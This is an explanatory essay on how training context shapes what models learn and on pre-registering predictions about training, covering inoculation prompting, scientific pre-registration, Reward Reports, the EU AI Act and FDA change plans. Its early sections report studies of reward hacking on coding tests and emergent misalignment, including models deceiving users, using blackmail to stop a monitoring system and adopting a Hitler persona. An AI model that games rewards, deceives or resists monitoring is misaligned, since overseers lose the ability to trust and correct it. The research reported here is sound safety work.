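Features and aims are not quite enough for a causal story, as a technique called inoculation prompting shows. Suppose a set of demonstrations answers coding problems with programs that work only on the test case in the prompt. A model trained on them learns to cheat. Developers using the technique add an instruction to every training prompt that asks for this kind of program, and leave the responses unchanged. They drop the instruction when they use the model, which then cheats much less when nobody asks it to.

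Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In the simplest experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned both traits when trained on these answers. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The team also trained the model on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers, and it then used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

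Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on Spanish answers has little to correct, so the model's general behavior changes less. This explanation requires the instruction's meaning to matter, and it does. When they trained models to write insecure code, an instruction that mentioned the insecure code reduced the wider misbehavior that such training causes, but a very similar instruction that didn't mention it had no such effect. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on a made-up fact worked only after the model had learned that fact, so what a signal teaches depends partly on what the model has already learned.

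Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B, another small open model, only on cheating programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, apparently because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. Four others, unrelated to cheating, worked much worse.

The effect can depend on small details of wording, however. In the experiment with the user who was always right, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues found a partial way to choose instructions in advance. The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behavior before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning that behavior, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The method failed in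 the fifth case because none of the instructions made the Qwen model cheat at all before training.

These experiments used demonstrations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to reproduce a result that Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, which covered behaviors such as deceiving users and using blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

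Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission beforehand. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged, but after the same reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no permission. Other documents taught the model a new association between reward hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning, and this association did carry over into its later behavior. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested only one model in one environment, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's stated beliefs as evidence for the second link.

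A third team, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), found no clear benefit. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter open model with six versions of the prompt. On the two tests where misbehavior was most common, the prompts that permitted or requested cheating produced the highest rates. But they ran each version only once, and a reply in the paper's discussion agrees that low rates and wide error bars make the result hard to interpret.

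Even where the technique works, it may tie the lesson to a context rather than prevent it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with an added instruction in the training prompts and almost never once it was removed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that bring back something like the instruction. They trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", using data that otherwise leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler in 31% of its answers when a prompt asks for a certain format. Without the instruction, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100%. Some of the models also took on the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

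The Anthropic result came from reinforcement learning, where a model reasons before answering and learns from its own outputs, so Dubiński and colleagues tested training that was closer to this. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they gave the instruction again, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own outputs and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Harmless instructions with similar wording no longer triggered misaligned answers in the model that had learned from its own outputs. Training on written reasoning also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

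Some of the apparent benefit may not come from permission. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can stop traits, including ones developers want, from carrying over to contexts without that prompt. Rephrasing the instruction across examples reduced this effect but also let more of the unwanted trait through. Wichers and colleagues got poor results from unrelated instructions, which suggests that this effect is not the whole explanation. Still, experiments that change the prompt between training and testing need a control with an irrelevant prompt.

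In each of these experiments, a difference in the prompts changed what the model learned from the same behavior. A causal story must therefore describe the training context as well as the reward. The context includes instructions and hints in the prompts, and regularities such as a user who is always right. The story should also predict what the model will do when that context is absent and when a similar one returns.

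### A complete registration and a vague one

This example and its numbers are fictional. A company wants a model that answers questions from documents and cites its sources. A language-model grader checks each factual claim against the passage cited for it. The reward is the share of claims that their passages support, from 0 to 1. An answer that correctly reports that the documents leave the question open gets 1, and an answer that ignores the question gets 0. In the company's pilot data, well-supported answers also tended to have more citations, be longer and sound more confident, so these are the three rival features.

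The registration opens with the date, the exact versions of the grader and the starting model, the list of training questions and the full text of the training instructions, which tell the model to cite a source for every claim. The causal story follows:

> The training signal is a reward that depends on whether the cited passages support the claims. The number of citations, the length of the answer and a confident tone don't affect it. From this signal, the model will learn to look for a passage that supports each claim and to tell the user when there is none. It will do so with or without the training instructions, and whatever it believes about the grader. There are three reasons to expect this. One training question in five has a complete answer in a single sentence with a single citation, so a longer answer with more citations earns nothing extra. One in ten has no answer in the documents,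 so a confident guess earns less than saying so. The starting model can already recognize a supporting passage in most cases, so training only has to strengthen that skill.

The company then lists its predictions. The first four are signal tests, which it runs before training, using 500 counterfactual pairs for each. The other five are model tests, which use 500 new questions each.

| Test | Prediction | What a failure would suggest |
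|---|---|---|
| Replace every supporting passage with one on the same topic that does not support the claim | Average reward falls by at least 0.50 | The grader does not check support |
| Add three citations that repeat support already given | Average reward changes by less than 0.05 | The grader responds to the number of citations |
| Make the answer half as long again by restating its claims | Average reward changes by less than 0.05 | The grader responds to length |
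| Make the tone more confident without changing any claim | Average reward changes by less than 0.05 | The grader responds to tone |
| Offer one supporting passage among five on the topic | At least 90% of answers cite that passage and no other | The model collects citations |
| Ask questions that one sentence can answer | Median length is less than 20% above the starting model's | The model pads its answers |
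| Ask questions that the documents leave open | At least 85% of answers acknowledge this | The model bluffs |
| Mention in the prompt that the grader counts citations | Average number of citations changes by less than 10% | The model acts on its beliefs about the grader |
| Remove the training instructions | Share of supported claims falls by less than 5 percentage points | The lesson depends on the instructions |

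The company calculates a 95% confidence interval for each result. A prediction passes if the whole interval lies within the stated limit and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the company may double the sample once. If it still crosses, the result is inconclusive. If a signal test fails, training does not start until the company has changed the grader and filed a new registration. A failed model test refutes the matching part of the lesson, however high the average reward is, and the company has to report the failure with its other results.

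The details of the tests matter as much as the thresholds. Changing "causes" to "may cause" would make an answer sound less confident but also change what the source has to support, so the editors may make only edits that leave the claim unchanged. Similarly, a model might read the remark about the grader as a request for more citations, so a failure on that row would be a reason to investigate further, not proof of reward-seeking.

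The model tests are necessary even if every signal test passes. Suppose restating the claims adds 0.04 to the reward, which is within the limit. When all the answers to a question have equally well-supported claims, the padded ones would score above average each time, so training would favor them. Over thousands of questions, the model could learn to pad. The company could set a stricter limit, but it would then need more pairs to show that the effect is small enough.

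A vaguer registration might read: "The reward encourages well-sourced answers. We expect the model to become more reliable and to cite appropriately, and we will monitor for side effects." Hardly any result could contradict this. The company could call the answers better sourced if the model doubled its citations, or call the citations more appropriate if it halved them. "More reliable" has no measure or baseline, and the registration lists no side effects to compare with the results. It also leaves out the rival features, so nobody would know which cases to build.

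The detailed version can still miss a rival explanation that nobody listed. Suppose the grader only looks for words shared by the claim and the passage. It would pass the first test if the replacement passages happened to share fewer words with the claims than the originals did. The company could catch this with replacements that repeat a claim's wording while denying it, but somebody would first have to suspect that the grader was matching words.

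## Pre-registration in science: what it does and how well it works

Researchers in medicine and psychology have already tried fixing predictions in advance on a large scale, through a practice called pre-registration. Before collecting data, they deposit a dated plan with an outside registry, stating their hypothesis, the outcome they will measure and the analysis they will run. Readers can then distinguish confirmatory results, which test a prediction fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which come from searching the data for unpredicted patterns. In medicine the practice is called trial registration. A 1997 US law first required it for some trials, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000.

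A registered report adds peer review before the results exist. Reviewers judge the question, methods and analysis plan, and if they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes a second, lighter review afterwards, which checks only whether the researchers did what they planned and whether their conclusions are reasonable.

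Both formats are meant to prevent p-hacking and HARKing. P-hacking is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting only that one. (A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.) HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is when researchers present an idea they got from the data as if they had predicted it.

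Suppose a researcher tests twenty independent hypotheses at the 5% level, and none of the effects is real. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers who know about all twenty tests can correct for this, for instance by requiring each result to be significant at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. Readers who see only the one successful test can't make this correction unless they can find the number of planned tests in a registration.

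People can do this without meaning to. *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi's philosophical defense of preregistration, borrows an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. A researcher expects Democrats to do better on a math test about healthcare and Republicans to do better on one about the military. The researcher could justify looking only at men, because they may be more ideological, or only at women, because they may be more sensitive to context. Someone who has already seen which group shows the effect will find the matching reason convincing.

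### Does registration change the results?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large randomized trials from before and after registration became standard. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

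In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had not been required to declare a main outcome, they could have presented one of these benefits as their finding. Kaplan and Irvin think the share of positive trials might then have been about the same as before 2000.

Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had to do better to show a benefit, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a shift away from placebo comparisons as the explanation, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo, but they do not claim that registration caused the decline. Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry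 opened, so many of them were probably under way before they were registered.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

A true success rate of 96% is hard to believe. Even if 90% of psychologists' hypotheses were true and their studies detected 90% of the true ones, only about 82% of results would be positive (0.9 × 0.9, plus false positives from 5% of the remaining tenth). Choi reports that, according to Scheel and colleagues, if the new format had made no difference to bias, the share of true hypotheses and the detection rate would both have to be above 90%, which earlier research contradicts.

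But researchers chose which format to use. They may have saved riskier hypotheses for registered reports, where a negative result would still be published, or those who chose registered reports may already have been more careful. Registered reports also combine an advance plan with early peer review and guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't show how much the plan contributed.

A study that Choi cites left out registered reports and found no convincing evidence that ordinary pre-registration prevents p-hacking or HARKing. It matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones. On average, 69% of results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, which detect more real effects and so could hide a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result. The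 study counted many results per paper, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis, which may be why its positive rate for unregistered papers is so far below the 96% they found. Even so, its findings suggest that much of the effect of registered reports comes from the review and the promise to publish, which registration alone does not provide.

Criticism led to the retraction of at least one paper that made a stronger claim for pre-registration. In the 2023 paper, Protzko and colleagues claimed that rigorous methods, including pre-registration, had helped them discover highly replicable findings. According to Choi, critics pointed out that the project had no control condition and that the team had not pre-registered its main causal claim.

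### How often researchers depart from their plans

Registration can work only if researchers follow their plans or say where they did not. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked this for the first articles to earn a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. They found 38 plans but set 11 aside because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. In the remaining 27 studies, the researchers followed their plan completely in two and disclosed every departure in one. In the other 24, they left at least one departure undisclosed or only partly disclosed.

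The undisclosed changes mostly concerned the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the articles' authors and corrected 14 of their 162 judgments as a result. They stress that a departure is not evidence of misconduct. Some authors had followed a reviewer's suggestion or corrected a typo in the plan, and others had left out details they considered trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and reported this. Following a flawed plan exactly would also make a study worse.

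Claesen and colleagues' method favored vague plans. They counted no departure when a plan was compatible with what the authors later reported, even if the article was much more specific. A team could therefore get a perfect score by committing to very little.

Their sample was small and came from a time when pre-registration was new in psychology. Other reviews have also found many departures from the plan. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, 65% of which had undisclosed departures. But the plans became more specific over those years, and researchers followed them more closely. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

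Medicine has had registries for longer and has a similar problem. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes a project that checked six weeks of trials in five leading medical journals. The journals all officially endorse reporting the outcomes declared in advance, but many of the trial reports had switched outcomes, and some of the journals were reluctant to publish letters pointing this out. A public record makes switched outcomes detectable, but only if someone compares the record with the published report.

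### Why a prediction might count for more

Choi thinks the evidence on ordinary pre-registration is too mixed to justify the practice, but sees a reason in principle for it in predictivism, the view that data support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them than if somebody built the theory to fit them. The strongest version, defended by the philosopher Ronald Giere, holds that data used to build a theory are no evidence for it at all, because they could not have refuted it. Most philosophers reject this version. In weaker versions, a successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else.

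A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows what that might be. Somebody flips a coin 99 times, and the results look random. Peter predicts every flip correctly without seeing any of them. Adel watches all 99 and writes them down. Both then say that the next flip will be heads. Their lists of 100 results are identical, but it seems reasonable to be nearly certain of Peter's and to give Adel's a 50% chance. Maher argues that Peter's success shows he has a reliable method, while Adel's list shows nothing about how well Adel can predict.

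Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. Adel's forecast then seems as good as Peter's, even though Adel only watched. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the data form a unified pattern or an arbitrary collection, and that predictions tend to accompany unified patterns. Choi adds that researchers can create a false pattern by leaving out results. In Choi's example, a paper reports 20 flips that alternate perfectly, but the registration shows that the researchers had planned 35. The full sequence has no pattern, and the alternation appears only after 15 flips are removed.

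The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains the advantage of prediction in terms of severe testing. Passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. In the earlier arithmetic, a single planned test at the 5% level would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Picking the best of twenty tests would catch it only 36% of the time, although the published result could look the same. The psychologist Daniel Lakens therefore argues that the purpose of pre-registration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. Pre-registration does not make the test severe, so a company that registers the prediction that its model will "become more reliable" has still chosen a test that the model can hardly fail.

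Evidence can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but scientists still count it as strong support because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. On this account, a registration's date is useful as proof that the researchers could not have used the results to form their hypothesis.

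An explanation devised afterwards can also earn support by correctly predicting something new. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as astronomers expected from Newton's theory of gravity. The astronomer John Adams showed that an unknown planet could account for the difference. His calculation did little to confirm the theory, since he had chosen the planet to fit the data, but the discovery of Neptune gave it much stronger support. Similarly, developers who work out after training why a model pads its answers can test their explanation on a case they did not use to find it.

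Finnur Dellsén argues that explaining data afterwards has one advantage over predicting it, because researchers who have made a prediction have a motive to adjust the data to fit it, and those who haven't can accept whatever they find. Choi replies that pre-registration removes most of this advantage by committing researchers to their samples and analyses. Choi adds that people who explain results afterwards also have favorite theories.

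### Weak theories and faulty plans

Choi also mentions a criticism from Szollosi and colleagues (2020), who say that pre-registration distracts from a bigger problem, underdeveloped theories. In the math test example, pre-registration would fix the analysis without making the theory more definite. The researcher could register an analysis of men only and follow the plan exactly, but a failed prediction would barely affect the theory, which could have justified an analysis of women just as easily.

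Supporters of pre-registration mostly concede this objection. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) want machine-learning researchers to adopt the practice, but they note that a team can pre-register a measure of success that has little to do with success in real use. They defend registration as a way to encourage forethought and to separate planned analyses from unplanned ones, a modest claim that leaves the quality of the theory to other methods. The objection should apply somewhat less to a causal story than to a bare analysis plan, because a causal story has to give reasons for its predictions and name the rival features, but those reasons can still be weak.

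Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) argue in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that valid inference does not require pre-registration. They dispute a statistical argument for it, which holds that researchers may use a set of data only once when testing a hypothesis. They answer that standard methods break this rule all the time. The t-test, for example, takes the number of observations, their average and their spread from the same data, and it is valid because statisticians worked out how that combination behaves. Researchers can even choose their hypothesis by looking at the data, provided that their calculations correctly account for how they chose it.

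Registration is still useful under their mathematics, because to account for a choice, an analyst has to know what it was and how it depended on the data. Researchers often don't keep track of this, and their readers can't reconstruct it. A registration is one practical way to supply the information, though a complete and honest log of every analysis would also work.

Devezer and colleagues also show that repeating a study does not protect against a faulty method. In one simulation, increasing X by one unit raised Y by 20, but the measurements of X contained errors. An analysis that ignored those errors put the effect between about 8 and 12, with 95% confidence. Further studies with the same flaw can reproduce a wrong answer almost every time. Researchers could have registered this analysis, followed their plan perfectly, disclosed everything and still been wrong. The same could happen in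 a signal test if every edit meant to change only an answer's length also changed its tone.

### Proposals for machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already have a safeguard. They train a model on some examples, compare versions of it on others, and are supposed to use a third set, the test set, only once, to measure how well the chosen version performs. Hofman and colleagues argue that this still leaves many choices open. Some of them showed how much these choices can matter in earlier work on predicting how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right nearly 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts do. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first result, as a success.

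Their template has two parts. Before any training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the inputs, how they will build the test set, and which measures and baselines they will use. After training, but before they open the test set, they record the method and settings they chose, any changes to the original plan, and whether they have already seen the test data. They are free to experiment between the two parts.

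Six doctoral students tried the template in 90-minute sessions. They had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables. Several needed reminders to commit to one option rather than list the ones they might try. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. However, when Hofman and colleagues asked the students what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which the template was supposed to prevent. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can show that researchers find the template usable but not that it makes their results more accurate.

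The machine-learning conference NeurIPS held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues describe them as workshops on registered reports, because reviewers accepted papers before the experiments were run. Registered reports require enough qualified reviewers, while simple pre-registration needs only a third party to date a document. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a dated entry in a project's code repository might be enough.

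Vaccaro (2026) argues for pre-registering experiments on how AI models behave in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier influence a later estimate. The experiment used nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for unusual answers. These choices combine into 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend.

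Vaccaro gave each version a score, where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below zero, where the models' estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could conclude that language models anchor much as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the opposite, depending on which versions the researcher chose to report. The researcher could even report a "consistent" effect in three models from different companies. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether the models anchor.

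Under the proposed template, researchers list the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rules for handling refusals and faulty answers, and the version and prompt of any model that grades the results. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Plans can have stages as long as researchers fix the rules in advance. For example, they might commit to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

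Vaccaro answers six objections. The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a welcome result, and compares them to reviews of existing medical studies, which cost little to redo but which researchers now often register. Another objection is that publishing the code is enough, because anyone can rerun it. But the code reproduces only the version that the researchers chose to publish, not the ones they abandoned.

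One worry is that any single version is arbitrary. Vaccaro answers that researchers can register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results. Another objection is that registration favors traditional significance tests, and Vaccaro replies that researchers can register estimates or prediction targets instead. A further objection is that registration discourages chance discoveries, but Vaccaro points out that researchers can still report unexpected findings if they label them exploratory.

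The remaining objection, which has a weaker reply, is that researchers can explore as much as they like and then register only the version that worked. Researchers who use the template are asked to disclose their earlier attempts, and Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier. But outsiders can't easily check how many prompts a team tried before the registration date, and language models make it easy to try many.

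### What carries over to a training run

Signal tests and model tests are experiments on AI systems, so the advice about experiments applies to them almost unchanged. The fictional company with the citation grader fixed the model versions, the number of counterfactual pairs and the thresholds. By Vaccaro's standard it still left gaps, because it did not say how it would handle answers the grader failed to score, or how many wordings of each test it had already tried on its pilot data. Those choices could decide whether the company reports a change of 0.04 or 0.06 when the limit is 0.05.

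Hofman and colleagues' two-part template also suits AI training. Developers could register the causal story before training, then add a second dated entry before testing the model. The second entry would record what they changed during training, which saved version they will test, and who has already seen the test questions.

Researchers leave the treatment in a clinical trial unchanged to find out whether it works, but developers train a model to use it. Suppose developers notice halfway through a training run that the model has begun to pad its answers. If they carry on, they get a clean test of their prediction but a worse model. If they change the grader, they may get a better model, but the registered account then describes a signal used for only half of the run. The Avalon-M1 team made hundreds of such changes to its training environments during its run.

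Staged rules can cover some of this. Developers might write in advance that they will repeat the length test every 500 training steps on the model's latest answers, and correct the grader if extra length raises the reward by more than 0.05. A change that follows such a rule is part of the plan. For a problem that nobody foresaw, the developers would have to stop and file a new causal story. Later tests would apply to the new story, and the record should show why the developers abandoned the original.

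If developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes its tests, the final pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, for the same reason that the best of twenty analyses is weak evidence. New test questions help, and Hofman and colleagues expect registration to matter less where new data keep arriving. But new questions of the same kind won't reveal that a model has learned to behave well only on that kind of question.

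A large drug trial can also have thousands of patients, while a training run produces only one model. Asking that model 500 questions gives a fairly precise estimate of how it behaves, but not of what the same signal would teach in another run. Jose and Stastny's five runs of the same setup, for example, gave noticeably different misalignment scores. A claim that a signal teaches a particular lesson applies to more than one run, so a single large run tests it only weakly. Developers who can't afford to repeat the large run could register the same prediction for several smaller ones, though a small model may not learn the same thing as a large one.

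## Records that already state what a system is optimized for

Several kinds of document already cover part of what a registration would contain. Researchers proposed Reward Reports for AI systems that keep changing after release. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation, which includes what a system is designed to optimize for. In the United States, makers of medical AI can file predetermined change control plans, which describe future changes to a product and how the maker will test them. Some AI companies also publish behavior specifications, which describe at length how they want their models to behave.

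How close each document comes to a registration depends on when the developers have to write it, whether it names the features that the training signal should reward, whether it contains a test that could prove the developers wrong, and who can read it. Readers matter because somebody has to compare the plan with the outcome.

| Document | Time of writing | Names the signal's intended features? | Contains a test that could fail? | Readers |
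|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Before training | Yes | Yes | Depends on the developers |
| Reward Report | Any time, with later revisions | Partly | Only thresholds for a review | Anyone, once published |
| EU technical documentation | By the time of sale, with later revisions | Partly | Test results, but no predictions | Authorities |
| Change control plan | Before the change | No | Yes, on performance | The US regulator |
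| Behavior specification | Any time, with later revisions | No, only the desired behavior | Not in itself, but people can build tests from it | Anyone |

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a record for systems that change the conditions they work in. A navigation app, for example, can send so many drivers down a shortcut that the shortcut becomes congested. Existing formats such as the model card, a short summary of a trained model's uses and performance, describe a fixed model. Gilbert and colleagues say model cards also leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expect of it, and "what evidence would challenge those assumptions". A causal story has to include much the same information.

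The template in "Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" has six sections, which cover the system's basic details, the intent behind its optimization, its relationship to the people and institutions it affects, its technical implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. In the section on intent, the most relevant here, designers state what the system is for and why they chose to train it rather than write its rules by hand. They list the measures that make up the reward and those they will monitor but have left out of it, and give their reasons. They also describe earlier cases of reward hacking in the same field and how the new system avoids them.

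The fictional company with the citation grader could fit much of its registration into these entries. The share of supported claims would be the reward measure, answer length and the number of citations would be measures to watch, and the failure modes could include other graders that favored long answers. But the company would not have to predict how the reward responds to longer answers or say what the model will learn, so it could complete the section truthfully without making any claim that a test could disprove.

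In the template's evaluation section, designers compare, where applicable, how the system behaves under alternative specifications, such as different inputs. De Haan and colleagues made a similar comparison with the expert's previous action. Designers report the results of these comparisons but don't have to predict them.

The maintenance section of a Reward Report states in advance how often the designers will revisit the report and which events will make them do so sooner, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold or a group of affected people demanding an audit. Such an event triggers a review, but the designers can decide afterwards whether it counts against their original account. A change log then records what they changed, when and why. Gilbert and colleagues consider the log the key difference between Reward Reports and other machine-learning documentation.

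Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag a reply as biased, inappropriate or lacking context, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later versions. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from material that Meta had published, with help from the chatbot's designers. It raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, who can veto its public use, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and which measures, possibly including conversation length, they use to judge performance. Conversations can get longer because people enjoy them or because the chatbot keeps failing to answer, so a registration would have to state which of these the designers meant to encourage and how they would tell the two apart.

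Gilbert and colleagues worked on the chatbot report after the chatbot's release, so it could not show whether anyone had foreseen what the feedback would teach. They based another report, on the film recommender MovieLens, on the system's published history, and invented the deployment and change log for a traffic-control system. The examples show that people can fill in the template for very different systems, but not that doing so leads to better predictions or fewer failures.

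The larger difference from a registration is that Gilbert and colleagues deliberately combine statements made before and after deployment in one continuing record. They want living documents that "dissolve the distinction between ex-ante specification and ex-post evaluation". They reason that some effects appear only when people react to a system, so nobody can specify them all in advance. But someone who reads only the latest version can't tell whether the designers predicted a result or adjusted their description to fit it. Keeping every version would solve this. The earliest one could serve as a registration if the designers included predictions, dated it before training and left it unchanged.

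### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation for a high-risk system to cover "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, which covers general-purpose models, has almost the same wording but refers to the model and its training process.

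These phrases come close to requiring a causal story, but a provider could satisfy them while saying very little. "The model is optimized for the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences" would be true without mentioning any feature of a good output. "The model is optimized to be helpful" describes the developers' hopes rather than the signal. For CoinRun, "the agent is optimized to collect the coin" would have been accurate even though the agent learned to run right. Neither annex separates what the developers intend, what the signal rewards and what the model learns.

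Other items in Annex IV would help an inspector investigate a failure. Providers must describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, explain why their performance measures suit the system, and record relevant changes over its lifetime. They must also keep test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A signed report shows what a test found and when, but not whether anyone had predicted the result or how many other tests were run.

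Annex XI sets extra requirements for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to highly capable models and could significantly affect the EU market. These providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and measures they used. Where applicable, they must also describe adversarial testing and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Developers use reward models and graders in alignment and fine-tuning, so a detailed description could include the features each signal should reward, though the annex does not require that much detail.

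The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The preamble to the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.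 Those standards will explain how providers can comply, so they could still make the phrase "designed to optimise for" more precise.

Providers of general-purpose models give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The public does not automatically see it. Companies that want to build a model into their own products receive separate information. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice (2025) covers both duties, and its signatories promise to keep the documentation up to date.

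Neither annex requires providers to write anything before training. Under Article 11 of the Act, they must draw up the Annex IV documentation before they put a high-risk system on the market, which can be long after training ends. A provider could therefore see what a model learned, then write down assumptions that make it look expected. Keeping the document up to date can make this harder to detect, because an inspector who asks for it after an incident may see only the latest version.

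### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that requires a plan in advance. Ordinarily, the maker of a medical device may need to apply again before making a significant change, which is awkward for software the maker wants to keep improving. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get a set of future changes approved together. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025 and replaces a version from December 2024.

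The guidance recommends that a plan describe the modifications the maker intends to make and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and that it assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The maker can then carry out the planned modifications without applying again for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also includes a flowchart and example scenarios to explain when a modification still requires a new application.

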